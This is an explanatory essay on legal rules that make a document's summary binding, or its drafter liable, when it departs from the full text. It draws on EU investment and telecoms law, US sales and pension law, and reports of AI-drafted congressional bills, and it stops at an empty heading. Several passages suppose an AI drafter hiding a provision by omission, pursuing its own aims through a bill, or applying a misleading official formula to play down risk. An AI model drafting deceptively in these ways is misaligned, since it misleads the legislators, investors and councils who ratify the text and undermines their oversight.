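# Making a drafter's summary binding, or its drafter liable when it departs from the full text

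## What a summary does, and how it can be given force

A summary is a short account of a longer document, written for people who have to decide on the document but will probably not read all of it. Summaries accompany investment products (as key information documents), insurance policies, pension plans, bills before a legislature and questions on a ballot. Usually only the full document has legal effect, so a person who agrees to it by relying on the summary accepts terms they have never seen. Some legal systems have given the summary force of its own by making someone pay when it misleads, letting it prevail over the full document, or voiding what people approved. AI systems now draft documents too, and the question is whether such a rule would remove an AI drafter's incentive to hide a provision. Nearly all the experience with these rules involves human drafters.

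The drafter is the person, body or AI system that writes the full text, which is the complete document that takes effect on approval. The ratifier is the person or body that gives that approval, such as a customer, a legislature or an electorate.

Ratifiers depend on summaries partly because the full texts are so long. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (Burke, 2025), by the head of the US House of Representatives' drafting office, gives the annual defence bill for 2025 as an example. It left committee at 1,008 pages. Members then filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338 of them, and the version that passed ran to 1,484 pages. House procedure does not depend on members reading all this. In July 2026, for the defence bill two years after that one, the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate, proposed that each amendment "shall be considered as read",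 which dispenses with reading it aloud. The proposed rule gives the amendments at the head of the committee's list ten minutes of debate each. It also lets the bill's managers bundle amendments together, with forty minutes for the whole bundle and no stated limit on its size. Members have a description of each amendment, one or a few sentences long, and the committee notes that these descriptions are "derived from information provided by sponsors".

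Even a short bill may need a summary, because a bill that amends existing law can mean nothing to a lay reader. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) cites the legal scholar George Yin on tax bills from the 1940s onward, some of which were "just a series of snippets" that only a tax specialist could read in context. The expert drafters also wrote committee reports to accompany those bills, and members of Congress used the reports to decide on the text. Even a member who read such a bill in full would have needed the report to understand it.

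A drafter can exploit this dependence. Suppose a city council is considering a 300-page water bill with a 150-word summary. The councillors learn from the summary that the bill pays for pipe repairs, which is true, but not that clause 212 lets an automated system set water prices without the council's approval.

At 300 words to the page, the bill has about 90,000 words, so the summary has room for one word in every 600. Most of what it leaves out is harmless, such as definitions, start dates and cross-references, and the omission of clause 212 is easy to miss among them. The drafter knows where everything in the bill is, but a councillor cannot tell a fair summary from a selective one without reading the bill, which is the work the summary is meant to save.

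A divergence is any material difference between what the summary leads a reader to expect and what the full text does. It can be a misstatement, which is a false claim about the text. The water bill's summary would contain one if it included the sentence "The council will continue to approve all prices." A divergence can also be a material omission, where the summary leaves out a provision that could have changed the ratifier's decision. The summary's omission of clause 212 is material because a council might well refuse to sign away its control over prices. An opponent could expose the misstatement just by comparing that sentence with the clause, but exposing the omission requires someone to read the bill, notice the clause and persuade others that it mattered. Omission is therefore usually the safer way for a drafter to hide a provision.

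### Three kinds of rule

If no rule gives the summary any force, clause 212 takes effect with the rest of the bill and the automated system starts setting prices. The drafter risks some embarrassment, and the council can repeal the clause once somebody finds it, if a majority still wants to.

Under a liability rule, the full text stands and someone pays for the harm the divergence caused. In the case of the water bill, the system goes on setting prices, and those who lost money by it can claim compensation. But many claims for damages require proof of reliance, meaning that someone acted because of what the summary said. This can be awkward to apply here, because the council relied on the summary when it voted, while the higher bills fall on households, most of which will never have seen it. A court would also have to estimate what the council would have charged had it kept control, and it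 is hard to see what sum would compensate the council for losing that control.

Under an override rule, the summary prevails where it conflicts with the full text, and the conflicting provision has no effect. The council keeps its power over prices, the pipe repairs go ahead, and nobody has to prove a loss. But the rule applies only if there is a conflict. The false sentence about the council approving all prices plainly conflicts with clause 212. If the summary deals only with pipes, a court would have to treat its silence as an assurance that the bill contains nothing else that important; otherwise there is no conflict and the clause still takes effect.

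Under a nullity rule, a misleading summary voids either the whole measure or the part that the summary did not disclose. Some courts treat ballot summaries this way. If the whole water bill is void, the money for the pipes is lost along with clause 212, and the council has to start again. The milder version, called severance, strikes out only the undisclosed part, clause 212, and leaves the rest of the bill in force.

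For clause 212, severance and a successful override have the same effect. Their effects differ when the summary contains a definite promise. Suppose the full text caps price rises at 5 per cent a year and the summary gives the cap as 2 per cent. An override rule puts the 2 per cent cap into force. Severance can only remove the 5 per cent cap, which leaves households with no cap.

### Who drafts, who summarises and who gains

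So far, the drafter of the water bill has also written its summary and wanted clause 212 to pass. But drafting the text, writing the summary and gaining from the measure are separate roles. A water company that wanted freedom to set its own prices might hold all three. Alternatively, a law firm might draft the bill for the company and the council's own clerk might summarise it. The clerk could still miss clause 212, but would have no reason to leave it out on purpose, so the firm could hide the clause only by placing it where the clerk might overlook it.

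Drafting a text, summarising it and gaining from it can fall to different parties. In June 2026 the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican in the US House, filed an amendment to the defence bill with a summary that opened with gibberish, including a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". According to *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, a member of Luna's staff had copied the answer of a chatbot, Anthropic's Claude, straight into the public record. Luna told the Post that using it for a summary was not illegal, and the Post found that House rules did not forbid it. The Advocate (2026) quotes a post in which Luna wrote that all House bill text comes from the chamber's legislative counsel, who may not use AI. On that account, the House's lawyers drafted the amendment, a chatbot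 summarised it, and the sponsor stood to gain. Luna's office was also the deployer, the organisation that puts an AI system to use and presents its output to others.

The sponsor's influence also shows elsewhere in the list that the House Rules Committee printed. One entry says an amendment would protect "a critical component of California's defense fuel supply chain" by keeping an oil pipeline system in operation. That may be accurate, but it is also an argument for voting for the amendment. Party offices supply their own descriptions too. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a guide to the same defence bill, describes a Luna amendment on military operations at the southwest border in two sentences.

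In *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, McQue interviewed Monique Priestley, a Democratic member of Vermont's House of Representatives, who uses AI to reduce long bills to a few clear sentences for colleagues whose support she is seeking. She is open about producing summaries that she stands to gain from. Nothing in the interview suggests that they mislead anyone. Vermont legislators have no paid staff, so the alternative may well be no summary.

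Congress has a summary writer without a stake in the outcome, the Congressional Research Service, which provides research to both chambers. Its director, Karen Donfried, told a House committee in June 2026 that the service had tried AI on its backlog of bill summaries and that less than 3 per cent of the results met its standards (FedScoop, 2026). This suggests that the service cannot yet rely on AI to clear the backlog. The figure doesn't measure how often AI summaries diverge from the text, because the service's standards may be exacting and a summary can fall short of them without misleading anybody.

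It is less obvious who gains when the drafter is an AI. Usually the deployer will. Priestley also told McQue of a serious worry that an AI company could favour its own policy interests by shaping the output of models that legislators use for drafting. The company would then benefit from a bill it neither asked for nor presented. An AI system could also conceivably pursue some aim of its own through the text, making it both the drafter and the beneficiary.

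### AI drafting in the US House

When Ted Lieu, a California congressman, introduced a resolution written by ChatGPT in 2023, it was a novelty. By August 2026 AI drafts had become a burden on the House Office of Legislative Counsel, the nonpartisan lawyers under Burke who turn members' proposals into statutory language. *AI-drafted bills take longer to fix than to write* (Stan, 2026) summarises an investigation by Owen Dahlkamp of Politico, who spoke to eight current and former officials familiar with the office. Congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to write legislation, and four congressional staffers told Dahlkamp that this was becoming routine. One person who had advised the office on the technology said that its lawyers spent longer repairing such drafts than they would have spent writing the bills from scratch.

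These accounts seem to conflict with Luna's post, which also claimed that no legislation is ever drafted with AI. The conflict is smaller if Luna meant the final text, since a draft can begin in a chatbot and go to the lawyers afterwards. Even so, in the Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, an aide in another Republican office said he writes amendments to spending bills with Microsoft's Copilot.

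The office was already busy before the complaints of 2026. Burke testified in March 2026, as Stan reports it, that the office drafted 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress (2023 and 2024), nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced. It also prepared 21,484 amendments. By the first session of the current Congress it had 78 attorneys, 58 per cent of them with less than ten years' service. Burke's testimony a year earlier gives the same count of bills and lists 68 attorneys in the second session of the 118th Congress, or roughly 450 bills per attorney over two years. These figures do not measure how much work AI has added, but they show why the lawyers have little time to spare for a bad draft.

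To speed things up, the office created a "formatting only" track. Burke explained that clients who bring their own text can use it to have the text laid out correctly "without any legal review". Burke did not connect this track with AI, but a staffer with a bill written by a chatbot could presumably use it too. Priestley told McQue that policy staff also worried that lobbyists might bypass the legislature's lawyers by putting AI-written language before a committee, though she knew of no case in which this had happened.

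House guidance allows staff to use AI to help write a bill but not to finalise it. Most of the staff The Washington Post interviewed for its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer did not know the rules, and nobody the Post asked could name anyone either chamber had formally disciplined for breaking them.

The lawyers report errors. Wade Ballou, who led the office from 2016 to 2024, expected AI to miss distinctions such as whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* lists incorrect citations of earlier statutes, and definitions of "state" that cover only the fifty states and so exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from federal programmes. None of these accounts alleges that a person or an AI system hid a provision from the members who would vote on it.

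A summary can still diverge from the full text by mistake. If a summary lists tribal nations as recipients of money but the bill's definition of "state" excludes them, the summary is wrong, and members who trust it are as misinformed as if someone had planned it. A rule that depended only on the divergence would apply whether or not it was deliberate. The accounts from the House are therefore good evidence that AI drafts reach a legislature with faults that matter, but we can learn almost nothing from them about how an AI drafter with a reason to hide something would behave.

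Engadget reports that staff who have AI write their proposals no longer have to learn the issue as deeply, and know less about what their own bills are meant to do. If the same office then asks a chatbot for the summary, the member presenting the bill may know no more about its clause 212 than the colleagues voting on it.

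## Damages for a misleading summary: key information documents in finance

Since 2018 the European Union has applied a liability rule to the short documents that accompany many investments sold to the public. The rule covers packaged products, such as investment funds and life insurance policies with an investment element, where the investor's return depends on assets that someone else buys and holds. *Regulation (EU) No 1286/2014* (2014), or the PRIIPs Regulation (for "packaged retail and insurance-based investment products"), requires the firm that creates such a product, its manufacturer, to publish a key information document before the public can buy the product.

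The document can be at most three sides of A4, with headings in the same order for every product. The manufacturer also writes the terms of the product and earns money from selling it, so it holds all the roles that the water company might have held in the council example. The customer is the ratifier. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union said it gave the manufacturer the task of writing the document because the manufacturer knows the product best. A manufacturer may delegate the writing if it can't practically do the work itself, but it keeps the legal duties.

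### A shield with exceptions

Article 11 begins by protecting the manufacturer, which "shall not incur civil liability solely on the basis of the key information document" unless the document is faulty in one of several ways. Some such protection is hard to avoid, because a three-page summary of a long contract must leave most of it out, and a manufacturer liable for every omission could hardly publish one.

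The same sentence contains exceptions, under which the manufacturer can be liable if the document is misleading or inaccurate, if it is inconsistent with the binding contractual documents, or if it fails to meet Article 8, which lists what the document must contain. Suppose a fund's contract imposes a 5 per cent charge on anyone who leaves within three years, while the key information document gives the charge as 1 per cent. An investor only has to compare the two documents to show the inconsistency. If the key information document omits the charge, the investor is still in a strong position, because Article 8 requires the manufacturer to disclose all fees and penalties for early withdrawal.

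This makes some omissions much easier to challenge than the omission of clause 212 from the water bill's summary. No law specified what that summary had to mention, so an objector would have to persuade a court that the clause was important. An investor has to argue that a provision was important only if it falls outside the Article 8 list, and must then claim that leaving it out made the document misleading.

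The limit on liability predates the PRIIPs Regulation. The UCITS Directive of 2009, which governs the standard type of European retail investment fund, introduced a similar short document called key investor information. Article 79 of the directive bars liability based solely on that document unless it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent with the relevant parts of the prospectus, the fund's full offering document. The key investor information must include a clear warning about this limit. Article 79 does not itself give investors a claim. It requires member states to limit liability in this way and leaves them to decide what happens when the limit does not apply.

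### Proving reliance and loss

Article 11 of the PRIIPs Regulation goes further and lets a retail investor claim damages from the manufacturer. The investor must show that the document had one of the listed faults, that they relied on it when investing, and that the reliance caused them a loss. The article does not mention intention or carelessness, and the recitals leave anything the regulation does not cover to national law, so a national court may have to decide whether a manufacturer is liable for an honest mistake.

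The loss can be harder to establish than the fault. Suppose an investor put €10,000 into the fund with the misdescribed charge and left after a year, when the holding was still worth €10,000. The investor owes €500 under the contract, but the key information document led them to expect €100. A court that puts the investor in the position the document described would award €400. A court that asks what the investor would have done with accurate information might reach a different figure. If the investor would have bought a similar fund with a 3 per cent charge, the loss is €200, and if they would have bought the same fund anyway, there may be no loss.

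Article 11 does not specify which of these measures applies. It leaves "loss" and "damages" to be defined by national law, although the recitals state the aim that all retail investors in the EU should have the same right to compensation. The trigger for liability is therefore the same throughout the EU, but the damages for a false statement can vary by country. Under any of these measures, the 5 per cent charge stays in the contract, and an investor who never sues remains bound by it.

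The regulation also limits who can sue. The manufacturer of an insurance product owes its duties under the regulation only to the policyholder, so a widow who receives the payout from her husband's policy cannot rely on them as its beneficiary. The seller must normally provide the document in good time before the customer is bound, but in some sales at a distance, such as by telephone, the customer may agree to receive it immediately after the transaction. A customer who received it then would struggle to show that it influenced the purchase.

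Article 11 makes only the manufacturer liable, but the term is defined broadly enough to include a firm that changes an existing product, for instance by altering its costs or risks. The manufacturer cannot use a contract term to escape liability, and investors can still bring other claims under national law, such as a claim against a bank for bad advice. The text does not distinguish by who or what wrote the document, so a manufacturer that had an AI system write it would presumably be liable on the same terms.

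### Whether investors use short documents

A claim based on reliance assumes that people's decisions depend on what the summary contains. But in the recitals, the EU's lawmakers warned that investors may not use the information unless it is short, and called for research into consumer behaviour, including tests of different ways of presenting the information.

In 2009 the economists John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian published *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?*, a test of the Summary Prospectus, a short document that the US Securities and Exchange Commission had introduced for mutual funds. They asked 186 non-faculty staff at Harvard University to choose one portfolio of share funds and one of bond funds, and randomly assigned them to receive full prospectuses or the short version. They found no evidence that the short version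 changed which funds people chose. Its main benefit was that people decided faster.

The participants also did not avoid sales loads, the fees an investor pays to buy into a fund. Some were choosing funds to hold for only one month, which leaves a better fund almost no time to earn back the fee. The economists calculated that these choices made sense only if people expected their portfolio to beat the cheapest one by at least 24 percentage points a year. They thought participants might have overlooked or misunderstood the fees.

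If investors overlook a fee that the summary states correctly, a manufacturer sued over a false figure could argue that investors overlooked that too, and so did not rely on it. The experiment does not settle this, because every summary in it was accurate. A reader who ignores a 5 per cent fee might still respond to an assurance that there is no fee. The experiment also used American documents, which lack the risk scale that European investors see. Still, its results cast doubt on any presumption that an investor who received a document acted on it.

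### Summaries of prospectuses

A company that offers shares or bonds to the public in the EU usually has to publish a prospectus with a summary at the front. Article 11 of the Prospectus Regulation of 2017 sets the liability rule for this summary, which has the same basic structure as the rule for key information documents. No one is liable solely on the basis of the summary unless it is misleading, inaccurate or inconsistent "when read together with the other parts of the prospectus".

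Those words may help the issuer. If page 140 of the prospectus clears up an ambiguous sentence in the summary, the issuer can argue that the two together are not misleading. The PRIIPs Regulation makes that argument harder for a manufacturer, because it requires the key information document to stand alone, and the recitals add that investors should be able to understand it without consulting anything else. The PRIIPs test is more useful for a ratifier who reads only the summary.

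The Prospectus Regulation is more explicit about omissions. Liability can also arise if the summary, read with the rest of the prospectus, does not provide the key information investors need to decide whether to invest. This is a general standard, whereas Article 8 of the PRIIPs Regulation lists the required contents. A general standard can cover a hidden provision that nobody thought to list, but the parties may then have to litigate over what was "key".

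National law supplies much of the detail here too. ESMA's *Annex V Final Report Civil Prospectus Liability* (2025) collects national regulators' descriptions of their own countries' regimes at the end of 2024, updating a comparison ESMA published in 2013. ESMA's accompanying report has separate chapters on who may claim, how culpable the defendant must be, how courts calculate damages and who bears the burden of proof. An issuer that offers the same shares in several countries may therefore face different consequences for the same misleading summary.

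### The German property fund

Court decisions that apply Article 11 of the PRIIPs Regulation are hard to find. The fullest test of a key information document so far is a set of German disputes over UniImmo: Wohnen ZBI, a fund that invests mainly in residential property. OLG Nürnberg's *Aussetzungs- und Vorlagebeschluss* (2025), an order of the Nuremberg Higher Regional Court, gives the facts. The fund held 765 properties, which made up about 77 per cent of its assets. Its key information document of December 2023 put it in risk class 2 on a scale of 1 to 7 and described the risk of loss as low. At the end of June 2024 the manager revalued the properties and cut the redemption price of a share from €50.74 to €42.26, a fall of 16.7 per cent. From 1 July 2024 the document put the fund in class 3.

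A consumer association, the Verbraucherzentrale Baden-Württemberg, argued that the fund belonged in class 6. It relied on an EU rule that puts a product in that class, whatever its past losses, if its price is not set at least monthly and there is no suitable benchmark to use instead. The manager calculated a redemption price every trading day but had each property valued only once every three months. The association regarded the daily price as an estimate built on old valuations. The manager replied that the daily price was the one that mattered because it was what investors actually received.

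The association sought an injunction to stop the manager from using the documents, rather than damages, so it did not have to find an investor who had read one and lost money. The Nuremberg-Fürth Regional Court ruled in its favour in February 2025. Under the judgment, published in the Bavarian state's legal database (Gesetze Bayern, 2025), the manager faced a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach of the injunction, or detention of its directors. The court also ordered the manager to pay the association €243.51 as a flat-rate reimbursement for its warning letter.

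The manager appealed. The higher court doubted whether a daily price based on three-month-old valuations could show how much the fund's value really moved, but in October 2025 it stayed the case and asked the Court of Justice of the European Union how to interpret the rule. It noted that German funds of this type held well over €120 billion and usually showed a risk class between 1 and 3. BaFin, the German financial regulator, had known how this fund classified itself and had not objected.

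Investors seeking money have had less success. In LG Bayreuth's *Anlageberatungsvertrag* (2025), a judgment of the Bayreuth Regional Court, investors who had put €10,000 into the same fund in February 2023 sued their bank to get it back. They claimed that they wanted only investments in the lowest risk class and would never have bought the fund had they known its true risk. Their adviser had shown them a product sheet that put the fund in that class on the banking group's five-step scale. But the investors had signed a record of the meeting that described them as willing to take risks and to tolerate occasional sharp falls in value and some loss of capital. One of them explained that they had ticked this category with possible future investments in mind. The court did not accept the explanation, and the claim failed.

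The court did not apply Article 11, because this was a claim about advice under German contract law. The case still shows the difficulties an investor may face in proving reliance. Apart from the investors' own account, the only evidence of what they wanted was a form that contradicted them. By the hearing in July 2025, neither the investor who gave evidence nor the adviser could remember the conversation in detail. The court also held that the bank had been entitled to rely on the fund company's own assessment, because it was not recognisably wrong at the time. An investor who sued the manufacturer under Article 11 would avoid that last difficulty, but would still have to explain why the form contradicted their account.

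A collective procedure may make it easier to sue over the key information document itself. Fiedler (2026), in *Offene Immobilienfonds*, reported in May 2026 that the Nuremberg-Fürth court had opened the way for a model case, in which a court decides once the questions common to many investors' claims. These include whether the fund's risk class was wrong and whether investors can claim damages as a result. A ruling on the risk class would spare each investor the cost of arguing about valuation methods. Each investor may still need to prove that they read the document and acted on it.

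*Potentielle Klagewelle bei offenen Immobilienfonds*, a note by the law firm Luther on the 2025 rulings, warned of a possible wave of damages claims against open-ended property funds. If that happens, it will be because a consumer body first challenged the document without having to prove reliance. The shortage of earlier claims is hard to interpret. Manufacturers may have written accurate documents because they feared liability. Investors may have decided that the sums were too small to justify a lawsuit, or that it was simpler to sue the bank that advised them. The German disputes are consistent with the second and third explanations, but one fund is too little evidence to rule out the first.

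### When the prescribed method misleads

In the cases so far, the manufacturer had some choice about what to write. But EU rules also prescribe calculation methods, and a manufacturer can follow one correctly and still give investors a false impression.

This happened with performance scenarios, the figures in a key information document that illustrate what an investor might get back under good and bad conditions. The original method derived them from the product's returns over recent years, so after a long rise in the markets, even the less favourable scenarios could look attractive. vLex's *The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) Recommendations On Changes To The PRIIPs KID* reports that the three European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities concluded in February 2019 that investors might form inappropriate expectations about their returns. They recommended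 that manufacturers add a warning about the limits of the figures.

It is not clear who would be liable to an investor who relied on such a scenario. Article 11 makes "misleading" a separate ground of liability and contains no defence for a manufacturer that complied with the prescribed method. Read literally, it could make the manufacturer pay for a defect in the official formula. A manufacturer would argue that it had no lawful alternative, because departing from the requirements of Article 8 is also a ground of liability. If a court agreed, the investor would have no claim under Article 11 against anyone, since the article does not cover the public bodies that designed the method. The supervisors suggested adding a warning, which reduces the manufacturer's risk but does not correct the figures.

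The manager of the German property fund raised a similar problem, telling the Nuremberg court that class 6 would itself mislead investors by presenting a fairly stable fund as speculative and suggesting high returns that it could not deliver. Heuking's *Discussions about the right risk indicator for open-ended real estate funds* (2025), a law firm's critique of the first ruling, gives figures in support. Volatility, a measure of how widely prices swing, is normally 30 to 80 per cent for class 6 but mostly 5 to 15 per cent for property.

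This argument has force, although the 16.7 per cent cut also makes "low risk" look like a poor description. The fund could also have had its properties valued monthly, which would have taken it out of the automatic class 6. Heuking objects to the cost. The manager spent about €2.2 million on external valuers for the fund in 2023, and Heuking expects monthly valuations to triple that. The higher court has asked the Court of Justice only what counts as a monthly price. The answer will settle which class the rules require, but it might not settle whether a manufacturer that shows the required class can still be liable for misleading people.

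A mandatory template therefore both helps and hinders a liability rule. It removes much of the drafter's freedom to choose what to leave out, and it gives the investor a list against which to check the document. But it also gives the drafter the excuse that it followed the template. A drafter that wanted to play down a risk could look for a prescribed formula that already did so and apply it faithfully. None of these disputes involves an AI drafter, but one that was good at finding such formulas could use the same excuse.

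### The law in late 2026

The EU has been revising these rules as part of its Retail Investment Strategy, a two-part package intended to draw more household savings into the capital markets. In November 2026, the European Parliament rejected only one part, a directive on investor protection that negotiators had agreed in December 2025, by 300 votes to 286, according to a report by the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. René Repasi, a German Social Democrat who opposed the directive, argued that it would have overloaded consumers with extra information about costs and products. The directive now goes to the Council, where the member states' governments vote.

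In a separate vote, the Parliament adopted the regulation that amends the key information document. EPRS's *Plenary round-up* (2026), from the Parliament's research service, describes the regulation's purpose as making risks, expected returns and costs more visible. Linklaters' *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, written before the votes, lists a new section headed "Product at a glance" among the changes. This section would be a summary within the summary, and a reader in a hurry might read only that part.

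The reform will also require manufacturers to base performance scenarios on realistic data and assumptions and to make them more forward-looking, according to RegTech Analyst's *New EU rules target mis-selling and finfluencers in investing*. This may improve the figures, but the change does not establish who pays if the new method also misleads.

Article 11 seems likely to remain unchanged. BILL's *Packaged retail and insurance-based investment products (PRIIPs)* (2026), an automated legislative tracker, lists ten amendments to the PRIIPs Regulation, none of which changes the liability rule, though the list may reflect the original proposal more closely than the final text. According to BILL, the new rules will apply 18 months after entry into force, while Linklaters expected most of the package to apply about 30 months after publication. Either way, the existing document will remain in use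 for some time.

The United Kingdom is replacing the key information document. After leaving the EU, it kept a copy of Article 11, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 11* (2020), which relies on UK law for matters that the EU version leaves to national law. An investor still had to prove reliance and loss. The new regime covers "consumer composite investments", the UK's term for broadly the same packaged products. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, published its final rules in December 2025, and the FCA's *Supporting informed decision making* (2025) gives 8 June 2027 as the date they come fully into force.

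The UK rules rely much less on a template. Burness Paull's *CCI final rules* explains that firms may design their own disclosures, and that the regulator expects them to use careful judgement and document it. Some measures remain standard, as CMS, another law firm, points out, so investors should still be able to compare core figures. The manufacturer remains mainly responsible for the summary. Mondaq's *The CCI regime* says investment platforms may present manufacturers' information in their own way without becoming liable for the product summaries. A small distributor that receives a poor summary can do little except complain to the manufacturer.

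With fewer prescribed formats, a UK manufacturer will find it harder to blame the template for a misleading document, but investors will have fewer content requirements they can accuse it of breaching. The record of the firm's judgement could become important evidence, because it may show whether the firm overlooked a provision or chose to leave it out.

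## Letting the summary prevail over the text: contracts, warranties and pension plans

When a summary misstates a charge, damages under the PRIIPs Regulation compensate the investor but leave the charge in the contract unchanged. An override rule would replace that charge with the one stated in the summary. Phone and internet customers in the European Union have something close to an override rule, because their contract summary becomes part of the contract. Members of US workplace pension plans had an override rule for years, until the Supreme Court ended it in 2011.

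### Telecoms contracts in the EU

Article 102 of *Directive (EU) 2018/1972*, the European Electronic Communications Code, requires providers to give consumers a free, "concise and easily readable" contract summary before they sign up. If that is technically impossible, the contract takes effect only once the consumer has received the summary and confirmed the agreement.

The template comes from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/2243* (2019). Its headings cover the services and equipment, internet speeds and the remedies if they are not met, the price, the contract's duration, renewal and termination, features for customers with disabilities, and other relevant information. The summary must state the fees for leaving early and the charges that apply once a customer has used up an allowance. For extra services outside the regular price, the provider need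 only note that the tariffs are available separately. A summary takes up one page for a single service and up to three for a bundle, according to EUbusiness' *Contract summary template* (2019), which reprints the Commission's answers to common questions.

Those separate tariffs can matter a lot. BEREC (2019), the body of European telecoms regulators, advised the Commission on the template and noted that in some countries more than half of consumers pay charges on top of the monthly price. It proposed that the summary link to the full price lists.

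Article 102(4) makes the summary "an integral part of the contract". It gives equal status to the longer set of information that the provider must supply before the contract begins. The provider may not alter either document unless both parties expressly agree. But the directive contains no rule on which prevails if they conflict.

Suppose the summary gives the fee for leaving early as €50, and the provider later demands €200. If the €200 figure appears only in the provider's general terms, the customer can argue that those terms altered the summary without express agreement, and should owe €50. If it also appears in the longer set of information, both figures are part of the contract. The customer could then rely on the EU's 1993 directive on unfair terms in consumer contracts, which says that if the meaning of a written term is in doubt, the reading most favourable to the consumer prevails.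 The provider would reply that there is no doubt, because the summary only abridges a document that gives the fee correctly. A national court would have to decide between these arguments.

If the summary omits the fee, it does not conflict with the full contract, so Article 102 does not cancel the fee. The provider has broken its duty to complete the template, and a regulator might take action, but the customer probably still owes the €200 unless a court refuses to enforce the fee because the term was unexpected.

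Few customers will know that the summary binds the provider. BEREC suggested an opening line telling them that the summary would form part of the contract if they accepted the offer, but the Commission left it out. The final template opens with three fixed sentences, the last of which refers the customer to other documents for complete information. A customer who finds the €200 fee in one of those documents could easily take that sentence to mean that the document prevails over the summary, and pay the fee.

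### A description as a promise

US sales law gives some descriptions a similar force. The Uniform Commercial Code is a model law whose sales rules every state except Louisiana has adopted. Under section 2-313, a seller's description of goods that is part of "the basis of the bargain" creates an express warranty, a binding promise that the goods will match the description. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but mere opinion and praise do not count. If the water bill from the council example were a product, "a fairer way to pay for water" would be praise, while "The council will continue to approve all prices" would be a warranty.

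A buyer also has less trouble with reliance than an investor under the PRIIPs Regulation. The official comment on section 2-313 treats a seller's factual statements as part of the bargain unless there is clear proof to the contrary, so the buyer need not show that a particular sentence led to the purchase. Courts differ on how far to follow this. In CBS v. Ziff-Davis (1990), New York's highest court let CBS, the buyer of a magazine business, sue over the seller's financial figures even though CBS had doubted them before it completed the purchase. The court reasoned that CBS had paid for a promise that the figures were right and did not have to believe them.

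Section 2-313 applies to goods, so it does not cover the summary of a pension plan, a service contract or a bill. But the parties to a contract can add a similar warranty with a clause such as "The drafter warrants that the summary is accurate and mentions every provision that could reasonably affect the customer's decision."

Suppose a firm buys maintenance for its machines at $1,000 a month for two years, and the summary describes the price as fixed. Clause 31 of the full text allows an 8 per cent rise after six months, and the supplier uses it. The firm pays an extra $80 a month for the remaining 18 months and can claim the total of $1,440 for breach of the warranty. The warranty is still a liability rule, but the firm does not have to prove carelessness and may not have to prove reliance.

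It becomes an override rule if the contract also says, "If the full text is less favourable to the customer than the summary, the summary applies." The supplier then has no right to the increase, and the firm can refuse to pay it. That helps a customer who would never sue over $80 a month. But if the summary does not mention price changes, it contains no term that could override the full text. The firm would then have to claim its $1,440 under the warranty, which covers omissions.

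A drafter with something to hide will not volunteer such a clause. A large buyer can insist on one, and a council could refuse to consider any bill that lacks it. An ordinary consumer does not have that bargaining power and would need a statute to require the clause.

### Clauses that disclaim the summary

Some drafters include clauses with the opposite effect. A precedence clause makes the full text prevail wherever it differs from the summary. An entire-agreement clause limits the contract to the full text, which excludes the summary. In a non-reliance clause, the customer declares that they have not relied on anything outside the full text, which undermines a later claim that the summary misled them. These clauses are usually in the full text, so a customer who reads only the summary won't see them. For example, the drafter of the water bill could hide clause 212 in the full text and add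 one of these clauses a few pages later.

Courts do not always enforce these clauses. Under section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code, words that negate an express warranty have no effect if they cannot reasonably be reconciled with it. But the section is subject to the rule that earlier statements may not contradict a final written contract, so an entire-agreement clause may exclude a summary that the buyer received beforehand.

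In ABRY Partners v. F&W Acquisition (2006), a dispute over the sale of a company, Delaware's Court of Chancery said that a buyer that has clearly disclaimed reliance on statements outside the contract cannot sue over them, even if they were lies. But a seller cannot use such a non-reliance clause to escape liability for deliberate lies in the contract's own warranties. On that reasoning, a summary protects its reader much better as part of the contract than as a separate document accompanying it.

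Article 102(4) of the telecoms directive makes the summary part of the contract, whether or not the provider wants this. It does not expressly forbid a clause giving the full text precedence over the summary, but a provider that used one to replace a price in the summary would have to explain why this was not an alteration.

### Pension summaries before 2011

US courts met the same kind of clause in disputes over workplace benefits. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, or ERISA, governs most private pension and health plans. The employer that creates a plan is its sponsor. The administrator, often the same employer, runs the plan and must give every member a summary plan description. Under the statute, the summary must be understandable to the average member, and accurate and comprehensive enough to inform members of their rights. *Inconceivable?* (Wiedenbeck 2025) explains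 that members may inspect the plan itself and can get a copy by writing for one, but only the summary reaches them automatically.

Bloomberg Law's *When the SPD and the Plan Conflict, the Conflict Should Be Resolved* (2010) collects the appeals decisions and argues the employees' side. In *McKnight* (1985), the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit held that an employer could not distribute a booklet to explain a complicated plan and then declare that the plan governs any inconsistency. By 2010, every circuit had adopted some form of the rule that a summary prevailed if it was more generous than the plan.

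The circuits disagreed about whether employees had to show that they had relied on the summary. The Third Circuit did not require it, because courts enforce contracts without asking whether the parties read them. The Tenth Circuit required employees to show that they had relied on the summary or had otherwise suffered from the inconsistency. It reasoned that without this requirement, some employees would receive a windfall, and the cost could endanger the plan for everyone else. The Second Circuit required an employee to show only that the faulty summary was likely to have caused harm, and the employer could then try to prove that it had not.

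The rule applied only when it favoured the employee. If the summary was less generous than the plan, the plan prevailed, so employers could not gain from a discrepancy. The Eighth Circuit worried that employers would otherwise issue plans that were silent on important points and later use the summary to fill the gaps in their own favour.

This would be harder to copy in a legislature. It is usually easy to tell which version of a pension plan favours the employee, but councillors may well disagree about which version of a water bill favours the city. A rule that let a bill's summary override its text would probably have to apply whichever side the summary favoured, and a drafter could then use the summary to change what the bill does.

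Omissions caused difficulty here too, because most courts found no conflict with the plan when the summary was merely silent. In the Seventh Circuit, however, a summary that fell short of ERISA's disclosure requirements could prevent the administrator from enforcing a restriction that appeared only in the plan.

### The CIGNA case

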